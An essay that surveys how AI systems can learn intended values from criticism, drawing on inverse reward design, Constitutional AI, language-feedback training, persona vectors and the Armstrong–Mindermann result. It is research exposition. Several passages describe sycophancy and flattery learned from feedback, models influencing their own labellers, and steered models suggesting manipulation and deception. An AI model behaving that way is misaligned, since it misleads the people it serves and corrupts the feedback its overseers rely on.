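The machine can ask about bad essays before one turns up. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new situations to the designer, who states a reward function for each. It treats each answer as reliable only for the situation it was written for, and uses the answers to narrow down the intended objective. Ideally it would choose situations that improve its performance after release, but it doesn't know what it will meet then, so it tries to choose those that will teach it the most about the intended objective. A writing assistant could show the developer a bad essay during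 testing and ask whether "praise the essay" still applies.

### A wrong model of the designer

This view depends on a model of how designers choose objectives. In their mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues treated a speaker's words as a reward function stated in language, and they noted that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions.

The essay case shows how wrong they can be. Suppose the developer thought only of good essays, as before, but the assistant assumes that half of the essays the developer had in mind were bad. A developer who wanted honesty would then have had a strong reason to say so:

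| Intention | Average value of stating "praise" | Average value of stating "appraise honestly" | Chance of stating "praise" (β = 1) | Chance of stating "praise" (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +1 | 0 | 73% | 95% |
| Honest appraisal | −0.5 | +1 | 18% | 1% |

With β at 1, the assistant becomes 80% confident that the developer wanted praise even for bad essays, and it still asks, but by a narrow margin. With β at 3, it becomes 99% confident and, if it maximises expected value, praises the bad essay without asking, as the literal assistant did. The instruction has not changed, and the error comes entirely from the assistant's beliefs about the developer.

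The method also can't find an intended objective that the system never considered. Perhaps the developer mainly wanted students to keep writing, which neither "praise" nor "honest appraisal" captures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They also assumed that designers' mistakes are independent of one another, and left systematic mistakes, such as always forgetting the same kind of case, for later work.

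One reply is that the system can be uncertain about the designer as well. The mushroom listener that inferred the speaker's horizon did this successfully. But the system's ideas about designers have to come from somewhere, and in Yudkowsky's proposal a young AI gets them from the programmers. He conceded that this is circular, since untrustworthy programmers would also call themselves trustworthy. He thought this was tolerable because an AI can test what programmers tell it. If one in five of the statements they label "99% certain" turns out to be false, it can learn to read "99%" as "80%". That works for factual claims, which the AI can check against the world. It is harder to see how the AI could check a statement about the intended objective, except against more statements and reactions from people.

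A system does not necessarily act on the difference between the stated objective and the intended one just because researchers recognise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that optimises an approximation of the true reward, even though the true reward is unknown and too complex to write down exactly.

### Objectives in prose, with reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI now describe in prose how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its language model Claude. Anthropic calls the text, *Claude’s Constitution*, a detailed description of its intentions and the final authority on its vision for Claude. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), emphasises that the text explains the reasons behind those intentions. Anthropic gives Claude the document to read and also uses it to produce training data.

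The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* (2026) quotes the argument for giving reasons, which is that good judgement in new situations requires "broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone brings up an emotional topic. Training Claude on this rule could make it behave as if ticking boxes mattered more than helping people. Like "praise the essay", the rule works in the cases its writers pictured and fails in others. Anthropic still keeps absolute prohibitions for the most critical behaviours. Explicit requests still count too. According to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* (2026), Claude shouldn't write code in a different programming language from the one the user asked for.

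A developer's reasons can supply some of the information that inverse reward design has to assume. "Praise the essay, because these are the prizewinners" shows that the developer had only good essays in mind. "Praise the essay, because beginners give up easily" makes praise for a bad essay more likely to be right, and adds a goal that wasn't among the original two. But a reason is another statement by the developer, and it can be incomplete in the same way as the objective it explains.

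OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can handle situations the instructions don't address. The first of its five core values is faithfulness to human intent. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), OpenAI believes that models that apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that models that secretly decide what people really want are paternalistic.

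Clubic describes an example close to the essay case. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once for confirmation and place the order if the user gives it. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the original request was about impulse orders.

Inferring the purpose of an instruction doesn't give the model permission to exceed its authority. In another example, the user approves a budget of $4,000 for a business trip, and the model must stay within it even if spending more would serve the user's interests. In a third, the user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and it learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether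 the user will pay.

The Model Spec also covers a problem that a model with a single designer leaves out: several people can give the same system instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A student who wants honest comments may therefore be using an assistant whose developer asked for praise. The assistant then has to infer what the developer meant before it can tell whether the two requests conflict.

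In the new edition, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that users' comments and the context are the evidence of how they want to be answered, which would include remarks like "That was mean". A user can explicitly ask for answers from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer such a wish merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear. In the essay example, that would rule out raising the C just because the model guesses that the student wants a better mark.

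The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), welcomed the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, including the advice to check when people might not endorse their own request on reflection. But he thought many of the new examples had answers that several considerations already supported, so they taught a model little about hard cases. The airline fee is such an example, because lying about a death would be wrong however the model read the instruction. Neither company claims that its models already behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still exploring training methods to help its models internalise the principles.

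## The view that language models have already learned what people mean

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on a model that has already learned roughly what the words in their guidelines mean. Neither company defines those words the way Bostrom's programmer would have to define "happiness". According to the third position, a language model learns these meanings by predicting human writing, before anyone rates its answers.

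Suppose many stories in the training text have a teacher hand back an essay and a pupil reply, "That was mean." In half of them, the teacher has mocked the pupil in front of the class, and an apology follows 80% of the time. In the other half, the teacher has made a fair comment in private, and an apology follows 20% of the time. A model that can't tell these scenes apart does best by giving an apology a probability of 50%, for an average error of 1 bit on the standard measure for such predictions. Telling them apart can reduce the error to 0.72 bits. Training reduces this error, so it favours a model that can distinguish mockery from fair comment.

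If that is right, the model has already learned the different things people mean by "meanness," and the student's complaint only has to show which one the student intends. Choosing among six equally likely meanings takes about 2.6 bits of information, or roughly three yes-or-no answers. Learning the concept from ratings alone would take far more information.

Someone who treats criticism as evidence could accept all this and use a language model to supply the prior. This would also fix a weakness of the regression, which had no feature for an unfair C and so could never attribute a complaint to one. Human writing contains many complaints from students about unfair marks, so a language model's prior can include that explanation from the start.

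However, training a model to predict text only rewards it for learning distinctions that affect what people write. If students who want comfort and students who want a better mark write the same things afterwards, telling them apart doesn't improve the model's predictions.

### What models could do before feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could already recognise good conduct. They had written 221 conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and ranked the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models picked the better reply well over 90% of the time. The researchers then added 217 harder cases, mostly about subtle harms, including some where an evasive reply was worse than a helpful and harmless one.

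Larger models did better on the combined set, and better still when they reasoned step by step. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would do about as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. These results support the argument from text prediction, but the researchers wrote the answer key, so the test measured how well the models agreed with one team.

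Using a criticism is harder than recognising a better answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked models to remove up to three named words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. Versions with extra training in following instructions did no better, at 35.8% and 6.0%. So in this test the ability depended on model size, not on the extra training. Current models are much more capable than either, though researchers dispute what even GPT-4's understanding of ordinary requests showed about AI risk.

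### Morality "in concept"

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) offer a philosophical version of this view. They define meaning as a relation in which one experience, the sign, picks out another, the object, and a concept as the whole set of such relations that something has. Children learn what "fair" means by connecting it with effort, reward and rules of behaviour, and a child who says "That's unfair!" draws on all these connections.

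In a language model, the sign is the text so far and the object is the next token (a word or part of one). Training repeatedly shows the model these pairs and adjusts it to predict the object better. Pock and colleagues treat the clusters of features that form inside the model as its concepts. Their definition doesn't require consciousness or intention.

Pock and colleagues then extend the account from individuals to societies. They describe fairness and kindness as "social objects", which many people have shaped over a long history and still use in conflicting ways. They regard all human text, taken together, as a very good model of this shared system of concepts, and a language model as an approximation of that text. They don't think lacking a body is a handicap here, because a body gives its owner a particular point of view and the aim is to capture what people share.

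On this account, a model has morality "in concept" before it is trained in how to behave, meaning that it has learned the many competing ways in which people use moral words. Morality "in content" would be a particular set of settled values. Training on people's ratings pushes the model towards the values of whoever runs the training. Pock and colleagues think this training can destroy some of what the model knew, although they accept that many practical uses require it.

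Pock and colleagues also concede that language models fail to prioritise contexts, which is how people settle on one meaning among several. This is important to the essay because a model might know all six things a student can mean by "That was mean" and have no good way to tell which one this student meant. They add that cultures with strong oral traditions leave little text to learn from, and that a model of an unjust society will reproduce its injustices.

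Much of the conclusion follows from the definition of a concept. If a concept is only a set of relations among signs, anything that predicts text well enough has the concept. A critic who thinks that understanding meanness also involves seeing what is bad about it will reject that definition, however well a model predicts text.

### How much of a criticism survives training

If a model can already understand criticism, reducing it to a number throws away useful information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of one answer reviewed as redundant but correct and another reviewed as compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need different changes.

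Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that improve AI systems through feedback in words. They put the training methods in order of how much of the language reaches the model:

| Kind of training | What it keeps | What could happen to "That was mean" |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | The full criticism, or an answer rewritten to meet it | The model trains with the remark in view, or on a rewritten comment |
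| Self-improvement | Answers that pass a check | The model writes several comments and trains on those that aren't mean |
| Process supervision | A score for each step | Each part of the comment gets a number |
| Preference shaping | A choice between two answers | The model learns only that another comment was better |

The methods lower in the table lose more information but are easier to apply at a large scale. The usual training from people's rankings belongs in the last row.

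### Rewriting the answer

Scheurer and colleagues call their method imitation learning from language feedback. For the essay, one round would go like this:

1. The assistant writes a comment, and a person criticises it in words.
2. A language model reads the essay, the comment and the criticism, and writes several new versions of the comment.
3. A judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers, estimates whether each version incorporates the criticism. The version with the highest score wins.
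4. The assistant trains to produce the winning version from the essay alone.

The score in step 3 is:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the judge model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the new version incorporates the criticism. Scheurer and colleagues averaged the score over five wordings of the question.

The student's words play no part in step 4, so the assistant should write the better comment next time without needing a complaint. But what it learns depends on how the rewriting model and the judge model interpreted "mean." If both took it as a remark about wording, the assistant learns to deliver an unfair C more gently. The person never sees the new version and can't correct the mistake. In the experiments, a single model did both the rewriting and the judging, so as judge it was likely to repeat any misreading it had made when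 rewriting.

Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a paid annotator described the most important fault of a machine-written summary, in whatever form they liked. Other people then compared new summaries with ones that humans had written:

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained model, with no further training | 22.5% |
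| GPT-3 trained on that model's first attempts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the rewritten summaries | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

The rewrites' lead over human summaries as training material is small relative to the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. Most of the gain came from the reward model, which had learned only from choices between pairs of summaries. Using it to choose among 64 attempts by the instruction-trained model also beat every kind of training in the table. Written criticism was useful, but it worked best when combined with the kind of rating it was meant to improve on.

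The researchers also checked whether the model's rewrites fixed the fault that the annotator had pointed out. They did so 57.4% of the time when the model saw the criticism and 30.8% of the time when it didn't. The second figure suggests that the model already had some idea of what people object to in a summary. The first is less encouraging, because the model still missed the main point of the criticism more than 40% of the time.

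The judge model was also weak. Its choice beat a randomly chosen rewrite 56% of the time, whereas the longest rewrite won 65% of the time.

### Letting the model criticise itself

Bai and colleagues had the model write the criticism as well. Their method, Constitutional AI, starts from a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When they tell it to rewrite the answer accordingly, it advises the user not to do it.

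The model criticizes and revises each answer four times, guided each time by one of 16 written principles that the researchers pick at random. They then train a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers didn't define any of those adjectives, because they expected the model to have already learned what they mean. If the judging model gives the first answer a probability of 70%, a preference model is trained to match that probability. The rest of the process works like training from human ratings. People supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, but the model supplied all of the roughly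 183,000 for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of harm. It was also almost never evasive. So a few general words could replace many human judgements when the model had already partly learned what those words meant.

Bai and colleagues found that the written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions usually improved the answers anyway. For large models, asking for a revision without first writing a criticism made no noticeable difference to harmlessness. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to be less harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model could diagnose what was wrong with a particular answer.

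Too much of this training made models "overly harsh" towards people who sent harmful prompts. Some also added stock reassurance, telling users that they were valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, in effect telling the model that it was being mean. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement by reading the answers themselves.

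### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues keep the criticism in the training data. Their feedback-conditional policy is a model that receives a request together with some feedback, and learns to produce the answer that got that feedback. Afterwards a user can put praise in the feedback slot, and the model writes an answer that would be likely to earn it. The model learns to approximate this distribution:

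P(answer | request, feedback) ∝ P₀(answer | request) × P(feedback | request, answer)

P₀ is how likely the original model was to write the answer, and the last term is how likely the answer is to attract the feedback. Made-up numbers for three kinds of essay comment show what this does:

| Comment | Original share | Chance of "That was kind" | Share when asked for "That was kind" | Chance of "That helped" | Share when asked for "That helped" |
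|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 70% | 5% | 16% | 30% | 63% |
| Balanced | 20% | 50% | 44% | 60% | 36% |
| Flattering | 10% | 90% | 40% | 5% | 1% |

Keeping the words lets the two remarks lead to quite different comments, whereas a single score would treat both as praise. But the method reproduces whatever drew a remark from students, even if the remark was undeserved. Students often call flattery kind, so asking for "That was kind" also makes flattery four times as common.

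Luo and colleagues add a second stage in which the model writes answers while aiming for praise, gets new feedback on them, and trains on each answer paired with that feedback. If an answer aimed for praise but got a complaint, the model trains on it with the complaint. If the essay assistant always aimed for "That was kind", an ideal version of this stage would raise the share of flattering comments from 40% to 61% in one round.

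The experiments used mathematics and general reasoning, with a model of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the feedback. The table gives average accuracy on each group of tests:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback in words, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Best method using scores | 38.4% | 47.5% |
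| Feedback in words, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method therefore roughly matched training on scores. It also gave people some control over the model through their wording. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the researchers asked for answers that would earn full praise, and 17.1% when they asked for answers that reviewers would call incoherent and incomplete. When the requested feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when the requested feedback was full praise.

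Feedback in the style of an ordinary user, which is vaguer and more emotional than a reviewer's, also worked. It gave 32.8% in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style feedback under the same settings. This is encouraging for remarks like "That was mean", but the feedback came from a language model imitating users, and it was about answers that were either right or wrong. Luo and colleagues also used correctness to choose the answers for the first stage, and numerical scores to choose which praise to ask for. Their tests of tone included neither a correctness check nor real users' opinions of the assistant's manners.

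Some words in the requested praise could destabilize training. When the praise mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and then shortened its answers again. Training remained unstable until the researchers removed feedback about length.

### When the criticism is wrong

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to use criticism may learn to follow it even when it is incorrect. The rewriting method has no safeguard against this, because its judge model checks whether a new comment incorporates the criticism without checking whether the criticism was justified. If the student deserved the C and calls it mean only because it is a C, the judge may well give its highest score to the version that raises the mark.

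Luo and colleagues require only that feedback not be deceptive, but sincere feedback can still be mistaken. If students sincerely resent accurate low marks, a model that optimizes for their praise will give fewer such marks.

A model that criticizes its own work avoids the student's bias but introduces its own. Tayal and colleagues point out that a critic with the same blind spots as the writer can't find the errors those blind spots cause, and that using one model as both writer and judge may amplify its biases. They recommend separately trained critics, and records of where feedback came from so that a system can weight it by how trustworthy the source is. Programmers can also check a complaint about code by running the code. The closest check for an essay is to reread it and decide whether it deserved the C, which requires the same judgement that the student has questioned.

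### Finding a trait inside the model

Lambert describes a method for finding traits in a language model's internal activity. It uses *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in research connected with Anthropic. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a trait. To find one, a person only has to supply the trait's name and a short description.

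For meanness, a capable language model would turn the description into pairs of instructions, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers average its activations at a chosen layer over each set of answers and subtract:

v = average for mean answers − average for kind answers

They can then steer the model by changing its activations h each time it generates a token:

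new h = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. If activations had only two numbers, those for the mean answers might average (3, 1) and those for the kind ones (1, 2), so v would be (2, −1). Steering with α = −0.5 would then change an activation of (2, 2) to (1, 2.5).

In Lambert's account, a model steered towards "evil" at a strength of 0.5 gave slightly less ethical advice but stayed mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggested manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Sycophancy likewise ranged from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. Before the model began its answer, its activations at the end of the prompt also predicted how strongly the trait would appear.

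Lambert also describes later work in which Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions, while vectors for different dimensions were roughly independent. For nine of the ten, measured personality changed almost in proportion to the steering strength.

These results support an important part of the text-prediction argument. Researchers needed only a description in ordinary words, and no hand-labelled examples, to find something inside the model that controls the behaviour. That would be hard to explain if the model had no internal representation of the trait. But the representation may not come from text prediction alone, since the models people steer have often had further training.

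It also does not follow that the model has the human concept. The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the mean answers use harsher words and also give lower marks, the vector for meanness contains both differences, much as the student's first complaint lowered all three weights in the regression. Steering the model away from meanness could then raise a deserved C to a B. The vector also depends on how the language model that wrote the instructions interpreted "mean", which may differ from what people mean by the word.

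A better test would use cases where the usual signs of meanness mislead. People would probably call a politely worded sneer meaner than a harsh comment that the student had asked for. If the harsh comment had the higher activation along the vector, the vector would be tracking tone rather than meanness, even if it steered the model well.

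## The view that criticism leaves too many readings open

The fourth position holds that any attempt to learn values from criticism leaves more than one reading of what people value, and that these readings can lead to different actions. For example, most mean comments are harshly worded, so a system that has learned to detect harsh wording will classify most comments the same way as one that has learned to detect meanness. Complaints about comments that are both mean and harsh can't show a developer which of the two systems they have built.

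### Many categories fit the same examples

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2008, in reply to Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that developers then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that intelligent would never confuse a smiley face with a happy person.

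Yudkowsky responded that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle whether they belong in the same category. If the training photos show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, the labels fit both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile". The difference matters only when the AI encounters a microscopic smiley face, which none of the photos showed.

Labelled examples give a learner no information about new cases unless it favours some ways of sorting them from the start. If each comment on an essay is described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is blunt or contains praise, there are 1,024 kinds of comment and 2^1,024 ways to sort them into mean and not mean. Each kind that people label halves the number of sortings that fit the labels. After they have labelled 1,000 kinds, almost 17 million sortings remain, and exactly half of them class any given unlabelled kind as mean.

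Testing the system on examples it hasn't seen may not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky retold a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified every photo in a held-out set correctly, but did no better than chance when the army tested it. The photos with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. An essay assistant could go wrong in the same way if every comment that students called mean had come with a low mark.

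Some new cases also raise considerations that never affected the old labels. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine can't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then was in that condition. People would have to argue about it, and labels made before that argument can't reflect it.

### When the labelling is the best explanation

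A language model doesn't treat all those sortings as equally likely. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, uses an ancient Roman to show why some concepts are easier to convey than others. A few gestures and the word "equus" are enough to make the Roman think of horses, although a horse is very hard to define. Potassium-40 is physically simpler, but explaining it would take a long chemistry lesson. The Roman already has a short mental code for horses, much as a language model may already have one for "mean".

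Steiner objects that a learner with such codes can still prefer a hypothesis that fits the labels better than the right concept does. The best explanation of a set of labelled examples is "the things the humans would give as examples", because it also accounts for their mistakes. Suppose people label 5% of comments wrongly, usually by calling a fair comment "mean" because it came with a low mark. A learner that has the right concept and treats the mistakes as random predicts 95% of the labels. One that models the labellers might predict 99%. Even if the learner initially treated the right concept as a million times more likely, about a hundred labels would be enough to make the model of the labellers more likely.

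More data and a more capable learner therefore make this problem worse. A system that aims at whatever people would label "kind" can succeed by influencing the people doing the labelling, for example through sycophancy.

Steiner considered treating the examples as moves in a cooperative game, much as an assistance game treats a person's actions. If someone trying to point at strawberries leaves out the plastic ones, the omission is a clue to what they mean, even if a good plastic strawberry would have fooled them. But the machine then has to identify which part of the world is the person doing the pointing. It could pick out the whole process that produced the examples, including the mistakes. Pointing it to the human instead raises the same difficulty again. Steiner concluded that a machine couldn't learn to interpret examples separately from learning to understand people.

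### What the student wants and how the student acts

Steiner's problem arises because labellers make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what a machine can infer about a person who makes mistakes of any kind. They assumed the machine already has the person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing about how the person behaves.

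They explain the policy π by a pair. One member is a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with the person if

p(R) = π

The student can illustrate this in a world with two kinds of comment and two possible remarks. After a complaint the assistant changes its tone, and after thanks it keeps the same tone. The student says "That was mean" after every harsh comment and "Thanks" after every kind one. These three pairs all produce exactly that behaviour:

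| Student | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants kindness and says so | +1 for each kind comment, −1 for each harsh one | Makes the remark that leads to the higher reward |
| Wants harshness and always acts against it | −1 for each kind comment, +1 for each harsh one | Makes the remark that leads to the lower reward |
| Wants only to say the words | 1 for "That was mean" after a harsh comment or "Thanks" after a kind one, 0 for any other remark | Makes the remark with the higher immediate reward |

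An assistant trying to give students what they want would write kind comments for the student who wants kindness and harsh ones for the contrary student, who always acts against their own wishes. The student who only wants to voice the criticism is already satisfied, whatever the comments are like. Asking students what they want doesn't help, because their answers are more behaviour to interpret. The contrary student wants harsh comments and so would insist on wanting kind ones.

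A planner could also ignore the reward function and still produce the student's behaviour. Such a planner is compatible with every reward function, so the student could want anything or nothing, as far as we can tell from the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues about how much reward a person can lose because of this ignorance. They measure the loss as regret, the gap between the best possible total reward and what the person gets. Suppose the assistant writes ten comments. If all ten are kind, the student who wants kindness gets 10 and the contrary student gets −10 instead of a possible 10, a regret of 20. Five kind and five harsh comments leave each student with 0, a regret of 10. No strategy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret, so an even mix is the safest choice here.

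### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Nobody believes in the contrary student, partly because the story seems needlessly complicated. When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule fails here. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Their proof takes any compatible pair and builds an absurd one from it:

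1. Run the planner on the reward function. This gives the student's policy.
2. Define a new reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
3. Attach a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

The result is the student who only wants to say the words. Each step needs only a short piece of code, whose length doesn't depend on how complicated the student is. So for every compatible pair, including the simplest,

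K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the extra code. The contrary student is easier still. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the two pairs differ in complexity by very little.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these steps briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program, but only if they already knew what the student wants.

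The size of the constant c matters more than the proof suggests. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the prior makes the student who wants kindness about a thousand times more probable than the contrary student. In reports published by NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one peer reviewer raised a related worry about an earlier draft and asked for an upper limit on c.

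Simplicity therefore favours an absurd pair only if the sensible pair needs a considerably longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, but leave this as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Ariely and colleagues, for example, found that the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the exact size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the student's complaint, "That was mean", but a full account would also have to specify how much of it came from the comment and how much from a night without sleep.

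The conjecture could be false. If people produce their remarks by planning to get what they want, the shortest program for the student's behaviour might already contain the sensible pair, which would then need hardly any extra code. The same reviewer first called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans. The result is therefore firm for behaviour alone, but less so when simplicity is also considered.

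Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the student who wants nothing stays simple even if the measure also counts a program's running time. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's plainer version of the argument, noted that the proof is specific to program length and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. He still thought the proof suggested those methods would fail too.

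### Looking inside

A machine could examine how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which means matching his bet. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his were stronger. If Alice judges by the cards, she expects to win, so she must want the money. If she judges by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose, so she must want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning would show which of the two she wants.

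That works only if the machine can tell which part of Alice's reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nothing in a brain is labelled that way. Even a complete and readable program can leave it unclear what an agent values. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. The switch may have coerced the agent, freed it from an obligation or changed what it enjoys. The same doubt applies to a student who stops complaining after a month of flattering comments.

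### The assumptions people share

People infer one another's values every day, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must be relying on more than behaviour and simplicity. They say people also use normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that people usually dislike what they complain about. The regression on the student's remarks also relied on this assumption. If it had assumed that complaints express approval, every weight would change sign and the fit would be exactly as good.

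This is a good answer to the absurd pairs. Almost any assumption that people share about minds rules out the contrary student, and a developer can build that assumption in. This answer is much less help in telling apart the six things the student might mean, because each describes an ordinary person. People also only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

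A developer could also assume that what people say about their wants is true. *Normative assumptions*, a post on this proposal, concedes that people sometimes lie, mislead or tell less than the full truth. A student who hopes for a B may do all three. The assistant then needs further assumptions about when students are candid, and these are harder to agree on than the assumption that complaints express dislike.

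### Assumptions learned from text

People may not have to write these assumptions down, because a language model could learn them from human writing. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. In one task, a person chooses one of several sets of objects, and an observer infers what the person likes. Over 47 such choices, when OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

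In another task, the models predicted people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems about gambles. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to what the humans had done.

So the model had learned how people interpret one another, including their habit of assuming too much rationality. This supports the reply strongly if the aim is to read the student as another person would, but less strongly if the aim is to find out what the student wants, because an observer who overestimates people's rationality will mistake some of their errors for preferences. Such an observer would mistake a complaint that came mostly from exhaustion for a settled dislike of blunt comments. The study used models from 2024,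 and choices are simpler to interpret than remarks.

Learning from text can't remove the need for an assumption. What onlookers would say about the student is itself behaviour, so a model can learn to predict it without running into Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But somebody still has to decide that the assistant should trust the onlookers, because that doesn't follow from the text. This is a modest decision, and most developers would make it without hesitation.

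Recent methods still build in a planner. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to help a robot infer which reward function fits an ambiguous demonstration, but assumes that people choose actions by the same exponential rule that inverse reward design applies to designers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that people act in the same way throughout. It studies someone who is still learning, which is closer to the case of a student just beginning to learn what kind of feedback helps.

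### When several readings are good enough

An assistant may not need to know exactly what the student wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise with the idea of ambiguity tolerance. Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless in a given application if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome.

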